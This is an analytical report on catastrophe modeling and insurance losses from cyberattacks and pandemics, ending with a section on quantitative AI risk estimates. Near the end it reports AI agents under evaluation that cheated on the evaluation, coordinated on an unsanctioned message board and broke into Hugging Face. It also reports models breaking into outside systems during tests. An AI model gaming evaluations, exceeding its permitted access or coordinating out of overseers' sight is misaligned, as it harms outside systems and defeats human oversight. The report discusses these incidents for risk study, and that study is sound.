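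The years with the most famous events did not have the highest loss ratios. The attacks on Change Healthcare and the car dealership software firm CDK Global, and the CrowdStrike outage, all happened in 2024. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) notes that the number of US claims rose by almost 40% that year. Yet the loss ratio was lower than in 2025, when no single event cost insurers as much.

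Larger individual claims help explain the 2025 increase. Among the insurer Chubb's customers with at least $1 billion in revenue, the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, while the number of claims fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies. The cost per 100 policies therefore rose by about a third, from $33 million to $44 million. Falling prices also push the ratio up. With the same claims, a 5% price cut would have raised the 2024 ratio from 48.7% to 51.3%.

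Loss ratios varied widely among the largest insurers in 2025, from under 4% at Starr to 88% at Berkshire Hathaway, but cyber insurance as a whole was still profitable enough to attract competition. In a more recent article, Dyson quotes a market participant who described claims as relatively benign, particularly in Britain.

Several medium-sized cyber events in one year could hurt insurers before a single very large one does. Guy Carpenter calls these events "Kitty Cats" and counts five between May 2023 and August 2024: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global, CrowdStrike and the data breaches at customers of the cloud company Snowflake. If all five had fallen within one reinsurance contract period, they could have cost the industry more than 10% of its premiums. Insurers can compare models with losses of this size sooner than with larger ones, but Guy Carpenter finds that model vendors disagree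 about them even more than about the largest losses.

### More than 100 potential catastrophes

Laux and Bole report that in six years CyberCube documented more than 100 events that could have become catastrophes, or about one every three weeks. Only the seven already mentioned cost insurers at least 1% of their cyber premiums.

One reading is that modelers overestimate how easily a technical problem becomes an insured disaster. Security teams fixed most of the 100 problems quickly, companies found ways to keep working, and few claims followed. This history suggests that a model's predicted losses are too high if it assumes that a flaw in widely used software will usually cause widespread damage.

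Comparing two of Guy Carpenter's estimates also supports this reading. After the CrowdStrike outage, the broker estimated that a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system could cost insurers $600 million to $2 billion. In 2019, when the cyber insurance market was much smaller, it and CyberCube had estimated a loss of $23.8 billion in the US alone for a scenario involving data loss from a leading operating system. The scenarios differ, and destroyed data may cost more than encrypted data. Still, the later estimate is less than a tenth of the earlier one, and a loss of that size would give insurers a bad year without threatening the industry.

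Insurers may instead have been lucky. Laux and Bole list three ways in which NotPetya could have been worse. The attackers exploited a known flaw in Windows and could have done more damage with one that had no patch. They could have targeted Western companies directly, whereas the multinationals that NotPetya hit were collateral victims of an attack on Ukraine. They could also have hit a part of the US economy where more companies had insurance. CrowdStrike's error could have been worse too. It was an accident that the company's own staff could reverse within two hours, and an attacker would have tried to prevent that.

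Counting near misses does not show which of these readings is correct. Suppose 100 potential catastrophes occurred in six years and none became a loss of twice the annual premium. By the rule of 3, the chance of such a loss from each event could still be as high as 3%. At about 17 events a year, that allows one catastrophe every two years. Applying the rule to the six years without a catastrophe gives the same limit, 3/6 a year, without counting any near misses. The 100 events would help only if analysts could separately estimate how close each one came to catastrophe, and for cyber events that estimate depends on much the same judgments as the models.

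The evidence is therefore reasonably good for small events and very weak for large ones. CyberCube's model gives plausible frequencies for losses of a few percent of premiums. For losses of twice the annual premium, Georgiou finds some reassurance in the joint malware model, whose results are similar in size to the tails of commercial models. But the joint model's inputs were meant to be close to the technical maximum, while CyberCube's model reaches 234% of premiums at a return period of only 200 years. If the joint model is near the limit for malware, CyberCube's rarer and larger malware losses are probably too high.

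Future attackers may also have better tools than those behind the 100 events. Hinton, summarizing the NAIC's 2026 report, writes that the average time between a flaw being disclosed and attackers first using it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours. According to the same report, a frontier AI system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and 99% of them had no patch when the discovery became public. An unpatched flaw was one of the three conditions that could have made NotPetya much worse.

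## Why did losses fall on policies that were not modeled for them?

Insurers usually run cyber models on their cyber policies and pandemic models on their life policies. But most of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on ordinary property policies, and most of the early loss from COVID-19 fell on business interruption and event cancellation cover. These were largely coverage errors, because the modelers had not counted the policies under which insurers paid the claims.

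### How silent cover builds up

Silent cover usually starts with a broadly worded policy, such as the "all perils" or "all risks" policies under which American insurers covered terrorism before 2001. The underwriter bases the premium on fires, storms and other familiar losses, and charges nothing for a new cause of loss that the policy does not exclude.

The exposure data don't show the problem either. Under coding rules at Lloyd's, underwriters used the two cyber codes only for products designed specifically for cyber losses. If a property policy covered cyberattacks only because nobody had excluded them, the underwriter coded it as property. An analyst who selected policies by their cyber codes would have missed such a policy, and a cyber model run on that selection would have shown no loss from it.

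This does little harm if claims arrive one at a time. Suppose an insurer has 2,000 property policies, and malware that shuts down a customer costs the insurer $10 million. One such claim a year affects the insurer's total losses about as much as a slightly worse year for fires. If one piece of malware shuts down 5% of the customers on the same day, the insurer owes $1 billion.

### NotPetya and the property insurers

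The drug maker Merck had the largest NotPetya claim. In 2017 Verisk's Property Claim Services (PCS) first estimated the insured loss at $275 million, according to Artemis' *PCS puts Merck malware cyber loss estimate at $275m*. That estimate came from a new service for losses on policies that explicitly cover cyber risks. PCS later raised it to about $2 billion, of which only $250 million came from Merck's cyber insurance. The first estimate was close to the loss on the cyber policies but left out the other seven-eighths of the total.

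Artemis gives PCS's figures for the whole event:

| NotPetya insured loss | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Merck, silent cover | 1.75 |
| Merck, affirmative cyber insurance | 0.25 |
| Three other companies, more than $100 million each | About 1.0 |
| All other claims | About 0.3 |
| Total | About 3.3 |

Evans (2018), in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*, reported that PCS attributed roughly 90% of NotPetya's insured loss to silent cover in November 2018. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* reported that by July 2019 PCS put about 85% on property policies without affirmative cyber cover. But two companies' claims made up more than 80% of the insured loss. Verisk thought that without those claims, the attack would have cost insurers about as much as a bad hailstorm in a single state. The 85% share therefore mostly reflects how two companies were insured,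 and a modeler should not expect the same share in the next attack.

"Silent" is also an imprecise word for these policies, because the insurers had put the cyber cover in writing. Merck's property policies counted the corruption of data and software as physical damage, and they covered income lost when a malicious act stopped the company's computers. Someone who sorted policies by type would not have looked for cyber cover in a property policy.

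Claims can also arise later under other policies. FedEx shareholders sued the company two years after the attack over its effect on the subsidiary TNT Express. Such a suit can lead to a claim on directors' and officers' insurance. FedEx lost about $1 billion, and Verisk calculated that if all of that became an insured loss, the industry total would rise by more than 30%.

### Merck, Mondelez and the war exclusion

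NotPetya reached Merck on June 27, 2017, through accounting software on a server in Ukraine. It infected about 10,000 of the company's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Merck had 26 all-risks property policies, with combined limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible.

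Merck notified its insurers in July 2017. In March 2018 they cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its forces or its agents. Merck sued on August 2, and most of the insurers formally refused to pay later that month. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Merck's law firm, Covington (2023), says Merck sued more than 30 insurers. Many settled, and by the time of the appeal eight were still disputing $699 million, just under 40% of Merck's cover.

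These insurers argued that "hostile" meant any government action that showed ill will. A trial court rejected this argument in December 2021, and the appeal court did the same on May 1, 2023. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the appeal judges held that this one required military action. In the older cases they reviewed, courts had applied war exclusions to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after a military flare drifted onto it, and to veterans' claims over the herbicide Agent Orange, but not to an airliner destroyed by hijackers. The trial court also said that the insurers had known cyberattacks were becoming more common but had left the exclusion's wording almost unchanged.

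The appeal court declined to define which cyberattacks the exclusion would cover, so its ruling offered limited guidance on other attacks. New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). But Merck and its insurers settled on January 3, 2024, just before the scheduled argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential.

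The secrecy also makes NotPetya's total uncertain. PCS's figure of $1.75 billion for Merck's silent cover equals the full limit of the property policies, but United Policyholders' *Merck's $1.4 billion cyberattack claim* gives a lower amount, and the insurers may have settled for even less. Comparing a model with the published total therefore partly tests it against PCS's assumption that the insurers would pay in full.

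The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with a single insurer, Zurich. NotPetya hit more than 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops, according to SC Media, and cost it over $100 million. Its property policy covered damage from malicious code. Zurich first agreed to advance $10 million, then denied the claim on June 1, 2018, citing an exclusion for war or hostile action. It withdrew the denial in July (Masters, 2022), but the dispute still went to trial. The companies settled on October 27, 2022, the day the trial was due to close (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*).

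One of these claims took more than five years to settle, and the other took six and a half. During that time, insurers had to renew their policies several times without knowing what the old wording would cost them.

### Is a closed restaurant a physical loss?

American business interruption policies usually pay for lost income only after "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. When state governments closed restaurants and dental practices in 2020, the owners argued that they had physically lost the use of their premises, or that the virus had damaged the property. Insurers answered that the buildings were unharmed.

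The University of Pennsylvania's litigation tracker counted just under 2,500 lawsuits over COVID-19 business interruption coverage, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers (mostly) successful on COVID-19 business interruption lawsuits*. Insurers typically asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial. By July 2024 they had won, at least in part, more than 80% of the 237 such motions decided in state courts and 96% of those decided in federal courts. These win rates, also from the tracker, appear in Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Scott Seaman Reviews Why "Insurers Have Won the COVID-19 Coverage War"* (2024). The law firm represents insurers, but an earlier, separate count shows the same pattern. Zigterman (2022), in *COVID-19 Map*, found 1,376 federal suits, of which judges had dismissed 515 and decided another 130 for insurers without a trial. Policyholders had voluntarily dropped 237. The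 insurer won the only case to reach a federal jury.

The highest courts of 16 states and the District of Columbia had also sided with insurers by July 2024, and only Vermont's had sided with policyholders. National Law Review's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025) describes two later decisions. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a physical loss requires an alteration to the property that makes it necessary to repair, rebuild or replace it. North Carolina's held that restrictions on restaurants could count as a physical loss, even though the restaurants could still sell takeout. On the same day, it enforced a contamination exclusion in another COVID-19 case, so the restaurant ruling helps only businesses whose policies have no such exclusion.

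Early rulings did not reliably predict the final result. Anderson Kill (2023), a law firm that represents policyholders, saw momentum in appeal decisions for policyholders in California, Louisiana and Alaska, but Hinshaw & Culbertson lists the supreme courts of California and Louisiana among those that ruled for insurers. In Pennsylvania, an intermediate court ruled for the dental practice, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision.

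Liability insurance could have produced a second wave of claims if people who caught the virus at a business had sued it. Baker (2020) reports a preliminary finding by two Yale researchers that most general liability policies had no virus exclusion. Some politicians proposed protecting businesses from such suits, which Baker notes might have benefited insurers most.

### The British test case

Many British business interruption policies had extensions that did not require physical damage, so the dispute in Britain was about what had caused the losses. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, brought a test case by agreement with eight insurers. The judges examined 21 sample wordings, but the result affected about 700 policies from more than 60 insurers and up to 370,000 policyholders, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance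 (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021).

A typical disease clause covered income lost because of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. The policy named the peril, so this was not silent cover, but the insurers did not expect it to pay for a national lockdown. They argued that the government had acted because of cases across the country and would have closed any given restaurant even if nobody nearby had been ill. By that reasoning, it would become harder for anyone to claim as a disease spread more widely.

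In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court accepted part of this argument, agreeing that the clause covered only the effects of cases inside the radius. But it held that every case in the country by the date of the lockdown was an equal cause of the lockdown, so a single case within 25 miles was enough to trigger cover.

Policies based the loss on the previous year's income, adjusted for trends in the business. The judges also ruled that insurers could adjust only for trends unrelated to COVID-19. Suppose a restaurant earned £100,000 in April 2019 and nothing in April 2020, and fear of the virus would have cut its income to £30,000 even without the closure. An insurer might have offered £30,000, but under the ruling the calculation would start from £100,000.

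To reach this result, the judges overruled a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel damaged in a hurricane. In that case the insurer did not have to pay for income that the hotel would have lost anyway because the rest of the city was damaged. Two of the judges, Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, had sided with the insurer in the earlier case, one as the judge and the other as an arbitrator. Few lawyers could have reliably predicted the overruling for a modeler. The FCA pointed out that the pandemic ruling would also make business interruption policies more likely to pay after widespread storms and floods.

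By March 2023 insurers had paid £1.41 billion in final settlements and £295 million in interim payments on unsettled claims, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). The final settlements averaged about £38,000. The £1.7 billion total leaves out contracts for large risks and policies with five or fewer claims. Not all of it depended on the Supreme Court's ruling, because the lower court had already decided many points against the insurers.

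### One clause, a billion pounds

In *London International Exhibition Centre v Allianz* (2024), the Court of Appeal extended the ruling's view of causation to policies that covered disease only at the insured premises, rather than anywhere within 25 miles. This allowed thousands of companies to claim, according to New Law Journal's *Businesses given green light for Covid claims* (2024).

In another case, the courts held that each claimant in the Arena Racing Company group had its own limit of £2.5 million per loss, according to Insurance Times' *'Businesses with multiple premises may have separate limits and sublimits of indemnity'* (2025). Under such a wording, a group of ten companies could claim up to £25 million for an event that a modeler might have capped at £2.5 million.

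Insurers won the dispute over furlough payments, the wages that the British government reimbursed so that closed businesses would keep their staff. Policies let insurers deduct any costs a business saved because of the closure. Policyholders argued that they had saved nothing, because they still had to pay the wages before the government reimbursed them. In April 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Gatwick Investment Ltd and others v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe SE* (2026). Policyholders also argued that they would have received the money without any local case of COVID-19, but the judges replied that the policyholders had needed the court to reject the same reasoning in 2021.

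3VB's *Supreme Court Judgment in Business Interruption Insurance Appeal* (2026), from the chambers of some of the policyholders' barristers, reports that insurers had deducted about £1 billion from claims on this basis. If the decision had gone the other way, insurers might have owed that much more, an amount equal to well over half of the £1.7 billion in the FCA's data. The two figures may not cover the same policies, but they give an idea of how much can depend on one savings clause. The insurance broker Aon cited litigation as one reason why estimates of the worldwide COVID-19 loss ranged from $40 billion to almost $100 billion.

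When the FCA reviewed how insurers handled the claims, it found that some had no easily accessible records of their policy wordings, so they could not easily have checked their exposure to these rulings.

### What insurers changed

Lloyd's responded to silent cyber cover by requiring every policy to state whether it covered cyber losses. The requirement appears in a bulletin of July 4, 2019, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019). It applied first to property policies starting on or after January 1, 2020. The last of four stages took effect in July 2021, according to slides from Lloyd's (2022).

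An underwriter could comply by adding cyber cover or by excluding it. If the underwriter adds it, the insurer can charge for it, record it and run a cyber model on it. If the underwriter excludes it, the insurer's loss is more predictable because the customer bears the damage, unless the customer buys a separate cyber policy.

NotPetya caused an economic loss of up to $10 billion, of which insurers covered about $3 billion. Property policies bore 85% of the insured loss. If exclusions had removed that share and nobody had bought extra cover, insurers would have paid about $450 million, or less than 5% of the damage. Their models would have looked more accurate, but the victims would have recovered about $2.5 billion less.

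Insurers also rewrote the war exclusion for cyber policies. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, published four model clauses that differ in how much they exclude. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) points out that one of them does not define "retaliatory" or "major detrimental impact", which both affect what it excludes. The most generous clause covers computers outside the country under attack. In a repeat of NotPetya, it would probably cover most of Merck's machines, but not those in Ukraine.

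In August 2022 Lloyd's tightened its rules on state-backed attacks in standalone cyber policies. James Burns of the insurer CFC, quoted by United Policyholders, says the new wordings are meant to exclude only attacks so severe that they "destroy a nation's ability to function." He thinks Merck and Mondelez should have had clear cover. If he is right, the exclusions would have little effect on the losses seen so far but a large effect on the largest simulated ones, which businesses are least able to bear themselves.

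These exclusions also add uncertainty, because the insurer's loss depends on who carried out the attack. The parties in the Merck case disagreed about this, and the trial court didn't need to settle it, but a court applying a state-backed exclusion might have to. Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* acknowledges that some state-backed attacks pose no systemic risk and that systemic risk has other sources. Criminals could therefore cause the same damage as a government, and the insurer would have to pay in full.

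Insurers then wrote their own versions of the wordings. Lloyd's sorted them into numbered types, and from January 2025 it barred syndicates from using Type 4 in new policies and Type 7 in reinsurance, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. This may reduce disputes, but the Lloyd's Market Association's *Compliant Cyber Clauses* gives no advice on whether a clause that meets the Lloyd's rules will work as an exclusion, since that depends partly on the law and the jurisdiction.

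After COVID-19, insurers mostly chose to exclude disease. Scott Seaman of Hinshaw & Culbertson says that American business interruption policies often had virus exclusions before the pandemic and that almost all of them do now. The change has mainly moved pandemic losses to policyholders. Seaman adds that proposals for a government fund to help businesses all failed, so American businesses have no equivalent of the terrorism backstop for the next pandemic.

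### How to model a court ruling

Modelers who treat every exclusion as certain to hold will underestimate losses. For example, CyberCube's estimate of how much strict exclusions would reduce US cyber losses is useful to an insurer only if courts enforce those exclusions. Modelers could instead give each exclusion a probability of failing.

Suppose an event has a 1-in-50 chance each year and would cause $10 billion of losses that insurers believe they have excluded. Lawyers think there is a 30% chance that the courts will reject the exclusion. If the event happens, the expected insured loss is 0.3 × $10 billion, or $3 billion. The actual insured loss will be either nothing or $10 billion, because insurers all use the same wording and will all win or all lose.

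The modeler can represent this by splitting the event into two versions. In the first, the exclusion holds and insurers pay nothing, with a yearly probability of 0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4%. In the second, the exclusion fails and insurers pay $10 billion, with a yearly probability of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. The table compares this method with simpler ones.

| How the modeler treats the exclusion | Average annual loss | 1-in-100-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
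|---|---|---|---|
| It always holds | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Every event costs the average, $3 billion | $60 million | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| It fails with a 30% chance | $60 million | $0 | $10 billion |
| It always fails | $200 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Entering the average of $3 billion gives the right average annual loss but the wrong exceedance curve. An insurer that used that curve to set its capital for a 1-in-200-year loss would hold less than a third of what it needed.

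The software must also simulate the court's decision once for all the policies with that wording. If 100 insurers each had $100 million at stake and their cases were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of about $460 million and would nearly always fall between $2 billion and $4 billion. With a single ruling, the standard deviation is about $4.6 billion, and spreading the exposure over many insurers or customers does not reduce it.

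Spreading the risk of adverse coverage rulings over different legal systems can help insurers. British and American courts reached mostly opposite results on COVID-19 claims, partly because the policies differed, and North Carolina's courts ruled differently from those in most other states. A model could therefore draw a separate court outcome for each combination of policy wording and jurisdiction, with some correlation between outcomes because judges read each other's decisions.

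Settlements narrow the range of possible losses. If policyholders with half of the exposure settle early for 30 cents on the dollar, insurers pay them $1.5 billion whatever the courts decide. Insurers' total loss is then $1.5 billion if the courts uphold the exclusion and $6.5 billion if they don't. The expected loss is still $3 billion.

A legal question also differs from a storm because once the highest court has ruled, the same wording will give the same result in the next event. A model that draws the legal outcome again for every simulated year would hide this. It is better to produce two loss curves, one assuming the exclusion works and one assuming it doesn't. In the first, this event never costs insurers anything, and in the second it costs them $10 billion once every 50 years. The 1-in-167 figure is an average of the two frequencies and is not the true frequency in either case.

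The 30% chance of failure is the weakest input. At 10%, the $10 billion loss has a return period of 500 years, and at 50% the return period is 100 years. A lawyer can seldom say which is closer when no court has considered the wording. Past results are of limited help, because American insurers won most of their COVID-19 cases but Merck's insurers lost on a clause that had been in use since the 1950s. Insurers also tend to rewrite a clause after losing a case, so the next event will probably involve wording that no judge has interpreted.

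## What does this record imply for numerical estimates of AI risk?

Since 2025, several research groups have estimated the harm from AI much as catastrophe modelers estimate the harm from storms or attacks. The groups describe scenarios, judge how often each will happen and multiply by the damage. They have even fewer past losses to work from than terrorism modelers had in 2002, but they can test what AI systems can do. Most of this work tries to turn test scores into expected losses.

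### From test scores to cyber losses

The non-profit SaferAI began with a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). No cybersecurity test at the time linked its scores to a real threat, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, so the first estimates relied heavily on expert judgment.

In December 2025 Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each kind, the expected yearly loss is

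number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Modest assumptions about how much AI raises each factor in a risk estimate can multiply into a large increase in the total. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack 50 companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $400,000 of damage per success. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the expected loss rises fivefold, to about $1 billion.

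Murray and colleagues estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using threat reports, case studies and police data. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain test tasks, drawn from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. One estimate assumed the best AI performance on these tests as of October 2025, and another assumed an AI system that could solve even the hardest tasks.

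Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached made these judgments for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary experts. When the researchers compared the two groups on the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the model's. The results for the other eight scenarios might therefore be much lower than human experts' estimates would have produced.

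At the 2025 level of AI, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. This is less informative than it looks, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. They think the expected loss fell in the other two partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, and removing a long upper tail lowers the average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

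### Worms and epidemics

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied rarer and larger disasters in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They surveyed 17 to 21 experts and experienced forecasters in each round, asking them to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the rare tools that a destructive worm needs. Under that assumption, the expected damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in their risk model, and the median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled.

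The evidence on the size of losses comes mostly from two worms in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The Federal Insurance Office cites $4 billion for WannaCry, so estimates of even a famous past loss differ by a factor of four. Halstead and Righetti's worst case is about $100 billion, ten times their estimate for NotPetya.

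The survey's forecasts for 2026 can't be scored against that year's actual losses, because neither forecast's condition held. The baseline forecast assumed no further improvement in AI, but AI improved within months. The alternative assumed that a study at the end of 2025 would find the dangerous capability, but Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had met that standard even by mid-2026.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the shares who could make a virus, avoid being stopped and actually try. It then applies the chance of an epidemic and the likely number of deaths. Official statistics can supply the number of trained people, but there is almost no evidence on how many would try. Righetti's baseline figures for that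 share range from 0.01 to 0.3 per million people a year. The AI scenario assumes that AI can help plan an attack and that a trial finds AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) used a survey instead of a model. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts how the risk of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would change if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

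| Estimate | Without the AI capability | With it | 90% range with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Righetti, expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers, expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 8,000 | 550 to 250,000 |
| Williams and colleagues, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.3% | 1.5% | — |

The reviewers saw Righetti's draft before they answered, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The ranges are also very wide. The top of Righetti's range for deaths is about 250 times the bottom, even though the model takes the AI capability as given.

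Researchers have since checked two steps in the argument from test scores to epidemics, and forecasters were wrong about them in opposite directions. Most of the participants surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected AI to match the top virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Then the non-profit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the result with predictions that 77 people made beforehand. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those with only the internet would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

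Those percentages represent only four or five successes in each group. By the usual statistics, the true success rate with AI could have been from about 1% to 13%. That range excludes the median forecast but not a modest benefit from AI. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about later models. It still shows why a test score is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people. The forecasters who answered again after the trial lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

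### The SaferAI model and the four kinds of error

Any of the four kinds of error in a catastrophe model could affect the SaferAI estimates. Frequency depends on the number of attackers, their attempts and their success rate. Criminals don't publish any of these, and what they do reveal usually concerns successful attacks. Terrorism databases have the same gap. There is no loss record for AI's effect on each factor, so estimates of that effect rely on the judgment of nine people and the output of a language model.

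Estimates of the size of losses have better support because victims sometimes report ransoms and repair costs, although these vary a lot from year to year. The more serious problem is that Murray and colleagues estimated average losses. An expected loss of $200 million a year could come from 500 attacks that cost $400,000 each or from one $10 billion attack every 50 years, and only the second could ruin an insurer. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), aims to estimate the chance that yearly damage exceeds a given amount, but the nine models give a range for the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modeling the largest losses separately.

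The nine scenarios cover a narrow range of events. All of them start with a human attacker, so they exclude accidental failures like the CrowdStrike outage, and none involves a worm. They also exclude entirely new kinds of attack, which Murray and colleagues say would need a different method. The estimates don't account for new defenses either, so they could be too high.

The results measure economic damage and include no policy terms, so a coverage error would arise only if an insurer used them. Insurers paid about 1.5% of the economic loss from WannaCry and about 30% of the loss from NotPetya. At those shares, an expected economic loss of $200 million would mean an insured loss of $3 million or $60 million.

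### An event type missing from the loss models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on the evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to FIE UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its own models broke into real outside systems during tests.

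None of the loss models described above included such an event. In all of them, harm begins with a person who wants to cause it. SaferAI also intended its method to cover loss of control over AI, but had applied it only to cyberattacks by people.

Others had considered the possibility without estimating a loss. A public survey about AI progress in 2025 included loss of human control among its topics, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In early 2026 METR examined AI agents inside four leading developers and concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", according to a secondhand summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. That was a reasonably good warning of the general danger, but it included no frequency or cost that an insurer could have used. Terrorism modelers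 likewise knew about small bombs before the Boston Marathon attack but had left them out of their models.

A modeler who adds this event type must decide how to count it. The 700 agents acted together, so they count as one event, not 700. Anthropic's four cases came from one company's testing and may not be independent either. To estimate a rate, the modeler also needs to know how many comparable tests ended without a break-in. Without that number, a rise in incidents could mean that agents had become more dangerous or that developers were running more tests.

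### Silent AI cover

CyberCube has approached AI from the insurer's side. It had already urged cyber modelers to start including AI, in CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting*, and CyberCube (2026) announced its own framework on September 1. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort AI losses into six "event families":

- legal liability for how developers built an AI system, for example over copyright
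- wrong information that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that the AI carries out itself, a family in which they place the Hugging Face break-in
- injury and physical damage
- criminals' use of AI
- failures at AI suppliers

The paper's inputs are court cases and reported incidents, including a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, a $243 million verdict after a fatal Tesla crash and a $25.6 million theft through a faked video call. Although its subtitle refers to a framework for quantifying the risk, the paper gives no probabilities or total loss, and therefore no range. The framework resembles a catastrophe model's event set without frequencies.

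The report also includes a grid that sets the six families against eleven types of insurance policy, from cyber to car liability. Insurers are meant to mark each of the 66 squares as covered, excluded or "silent / unclear". CyberCube left the grid blank because the answers depend on each insurer's wording. In *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, Hinton (2026) considers the grid the most useful page in the report. A filled-in grid would have looked more authoritative, but it would have hidden the coverage assumptions that caused so much trouble after NotPetya and COVID-19.

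AI makes some of these assumptions harder to make. Cyber policies often distinguish malicious acts from accidents. Hinton describes an intrusion at an Australian energy utility in which an AI system helping the intruder knocked a firewall offline. The intruder wanted access and had not asked for an outage, so a lawyer could argue that the outage was malicious or that it was accidental.

Suppose a faulty update causes AI agents at 1,000 companies to pay their suppliers twice, and each company loses $200,000 that it can't recover. A crime policy may require a thief, a cyber policy may require a security failure, and liability insurance pays only if someone else suffers the loss. Depending on the policies' wording, insurers might owe nothing or most of the $200 million.

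Insurers also have trouble finding out what they are exposed to. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for. Questionnaires help a little, though the answers soon go out of date. Laux and colleagues expect insurers to respond as they did to silent cyber cover, by excluding AI from some policies, adding it explicitly to others and considering separate AI insurance. Until then, an insurer that applies an AI risk model only to its AI policies could miss most of its exposure.

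### The case for and against explicit numbers

People who build these models defend numerical estimates mainly on the grounds that they show where experts disagree. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the typical expert and the typical forecaster agreed on the rough size of the risk but disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level hackers are. A verbal rating such as "high risk" would have hidden that disagreement. Agreement on a total can be misleading, as it was after the Tohoku earthquake, when errors in the estimates for separate kinds of insurance canceled out.

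Numerical estimates also help people rank risks, and people can correct these estimates as new evidence arrives. Parry and colleagues could measure how much the laboratory trial changed forecasters' minds only because the forecasters had given probabilities beforehand. People who refuse to estimate a risk can still act on an implicit estimate. Before September 11, 2001, insurers had no explicit estimate for terrorism, and in practice they treated the risk as zero.

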